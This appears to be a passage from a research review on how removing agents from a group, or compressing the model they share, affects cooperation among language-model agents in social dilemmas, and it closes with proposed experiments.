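No published study appears to have measured how much language-model agents cooperate in a social dilemma before and after an operator removes some of them. Older simulations with simple agents come closer. Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, placed 5,000 players in a network where most had a few neighbours and a small number had very many. Each player played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and strategies that earned more tended to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

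Removing up to 6% of the players at random made almost no difference to how many cooperated in the end. When the 3% with the most links were removed, defectors replaced as many as 87% of the cooperators when the temptation to defect was strongest. Cooperation depends on the best-connected players because a well-connected cooperator earns a lot from its cooperative neighbours, and they copy it. If a defector holds that position, it turns its neighbours into defectors and has nobody left to exploit, so cooperators can replace it.

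*Impact of link deletions on public cooperation in scale-free networks* (Jiang, Perc and colleagues, 2011) found that deleting the links of the best-connected players mostly reduced cooperation in public goods games too. The harm was greatest when the multiplier was low and almost disappeared when it was above about 3.74. At some multipliers, cooperation recovered slightly after very many deletions, because small groups of cooperators became almost isolated from defectors.

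AgentDropout cuts the agents with the weakest links, so it wouldn't deliberately remove the best-connected ones. An operator might remove them, though, by cutting the agents that read the most messages to save money. We can't tell from the simulations how much losing them would matter in a team of six language models, because the models may not copy whichever neighbour earns most.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* studies *GovSim-SelfGovern*, a shared fishery where language-model agents can vote to expel each other. In the harshest version, five agents each need 7 fish per round, but the lake can eventually supply only 28, enough for four. Agents often proposed laws that would expel someone, but when the ballot preview named the victim, they passed only 1.6% of them. When researchers showed agents the same law in controlled tests, 8% voted for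 it if the preview named the victim, and 55% did if the expulsion would happen later.

All seven groups that first expelled a member in the opening three rounds survived, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The sample is small, and groups healthy enough to act early may have survived anyway. Survival also doesn't show whether the remaining agents cooperated more after the expulsion.

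### Compressing a model that all the agents share

An operator can also save money by compressing the model instead of removing agents. Quantisation stores the model's numbers less precisely, pruning deletes some of its parameters, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If all the agents share the model, any of these methods changes every agent. If compression lowered each agent's chance of cooperating in the four-agent game from 90% to 70%, every agent's expected payoff would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. Comparing the agents with each other would not reveal the drop, because they would all have changed in the same way.

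Compression can damage a group more than a single agent. Koo, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems*, halved the number of experts in a model that served whole groups of agents. Experts are sub-networks, only a few of which are active for each token. Three standard methods, which each kept one fixed set of experts for all agents, lowered average accuracy from 82.2% to between 46.7% and 67.3%. Choosing a separate set for each agent and task lowered it only to 75.9%. Agents with different roles rely on different experts, and an expert that only one role needs looks unimportant on average.

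The same thing might happen to cooperation. If the operator runs the model on ordinary text to choose which parts to keep, parts that matter only when a partner defects could look unimportant. Koo and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't test this.

Other studies measure abilities that cooperation may depend on. *UniComp* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on explicit moral choices and on "awareness", which includes taking someone else's perspective. Storing the weights in 4 bits left both scores almost unchanged. Deleting half the weights with one common method lowered the moral score from 98.6 to 90.1 and awareness from 81.1 to 54.9. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that compression mainly weakens reasoning about hidden beliefs and intentions. Neither result shows whether compressed agents would cooperate less, since an agent that misreads its partner might fail to reciprocate but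 might also miss a chance to exploit that partner.

A good score on ordinary tasks isn't very reassuring either. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that task success could not distinguish a 4-bit agent from a full-precision one, although the 4-bit agent had more failures of other kinds.

Distillation can quickly change how an agent treats others. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) gave one agent $100 and told it to keep as much as it could, while another tried to persuade it to give the money away. A small model gave away 95% of its money before distillation and 1% after learning from two models that never lost. This game isn't a social dilemma, because a gift only moves money from one agent to the other. A model that has learned to refuse such requests might also refuse to contribute to a group, but the researchers didn't test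 that.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test of removing members could start with groups of eight language-model agents playing a repeated public goods game. Some would cooperate unconditionally, some would reciprocate and two would defect. Researchers would then remove two agents from each group. Depending on the group, they would choose the two at random, by lowest individual payoff, by lowest difference reward, or by link weights learned in the style of AgentDropout.

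The researchers would also have to adjust the multiplier, k. With k fixed at 2, the gain from defecting falls from 0.75 in a group of eight to 0.67 in a group of six, so the agents might cooperate more just because the group was smaller. Lowering k to 1.5 for the smaller group would keep the gain at 0.75. After the removal, the researchers would record each remaining agent's behaviour as well as the group's average payoff. They would also train a new opponent to exploit the group, to test whether a rule had removed the agents that restrained defectors.

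To test compression, researchers would have a full-size model and its quantised, pruned and distilled versions play the same games at several costs of cooperation. Each version would also respond to identical records of past play and answer questions about the rules, to separate a loss of cooperation from a loss of understanding. Groups that mixed full-size and compressed copies would show whether one kind exploited the other. The researchers could also make two pruned versions, using ordinary text to decide which parts of the model to keep in the first and text that included social dilemmas in the second. If only the first cooperated less than the full-size model, an operator could avoid the loss by including social dilemmas in the text used for pruning.
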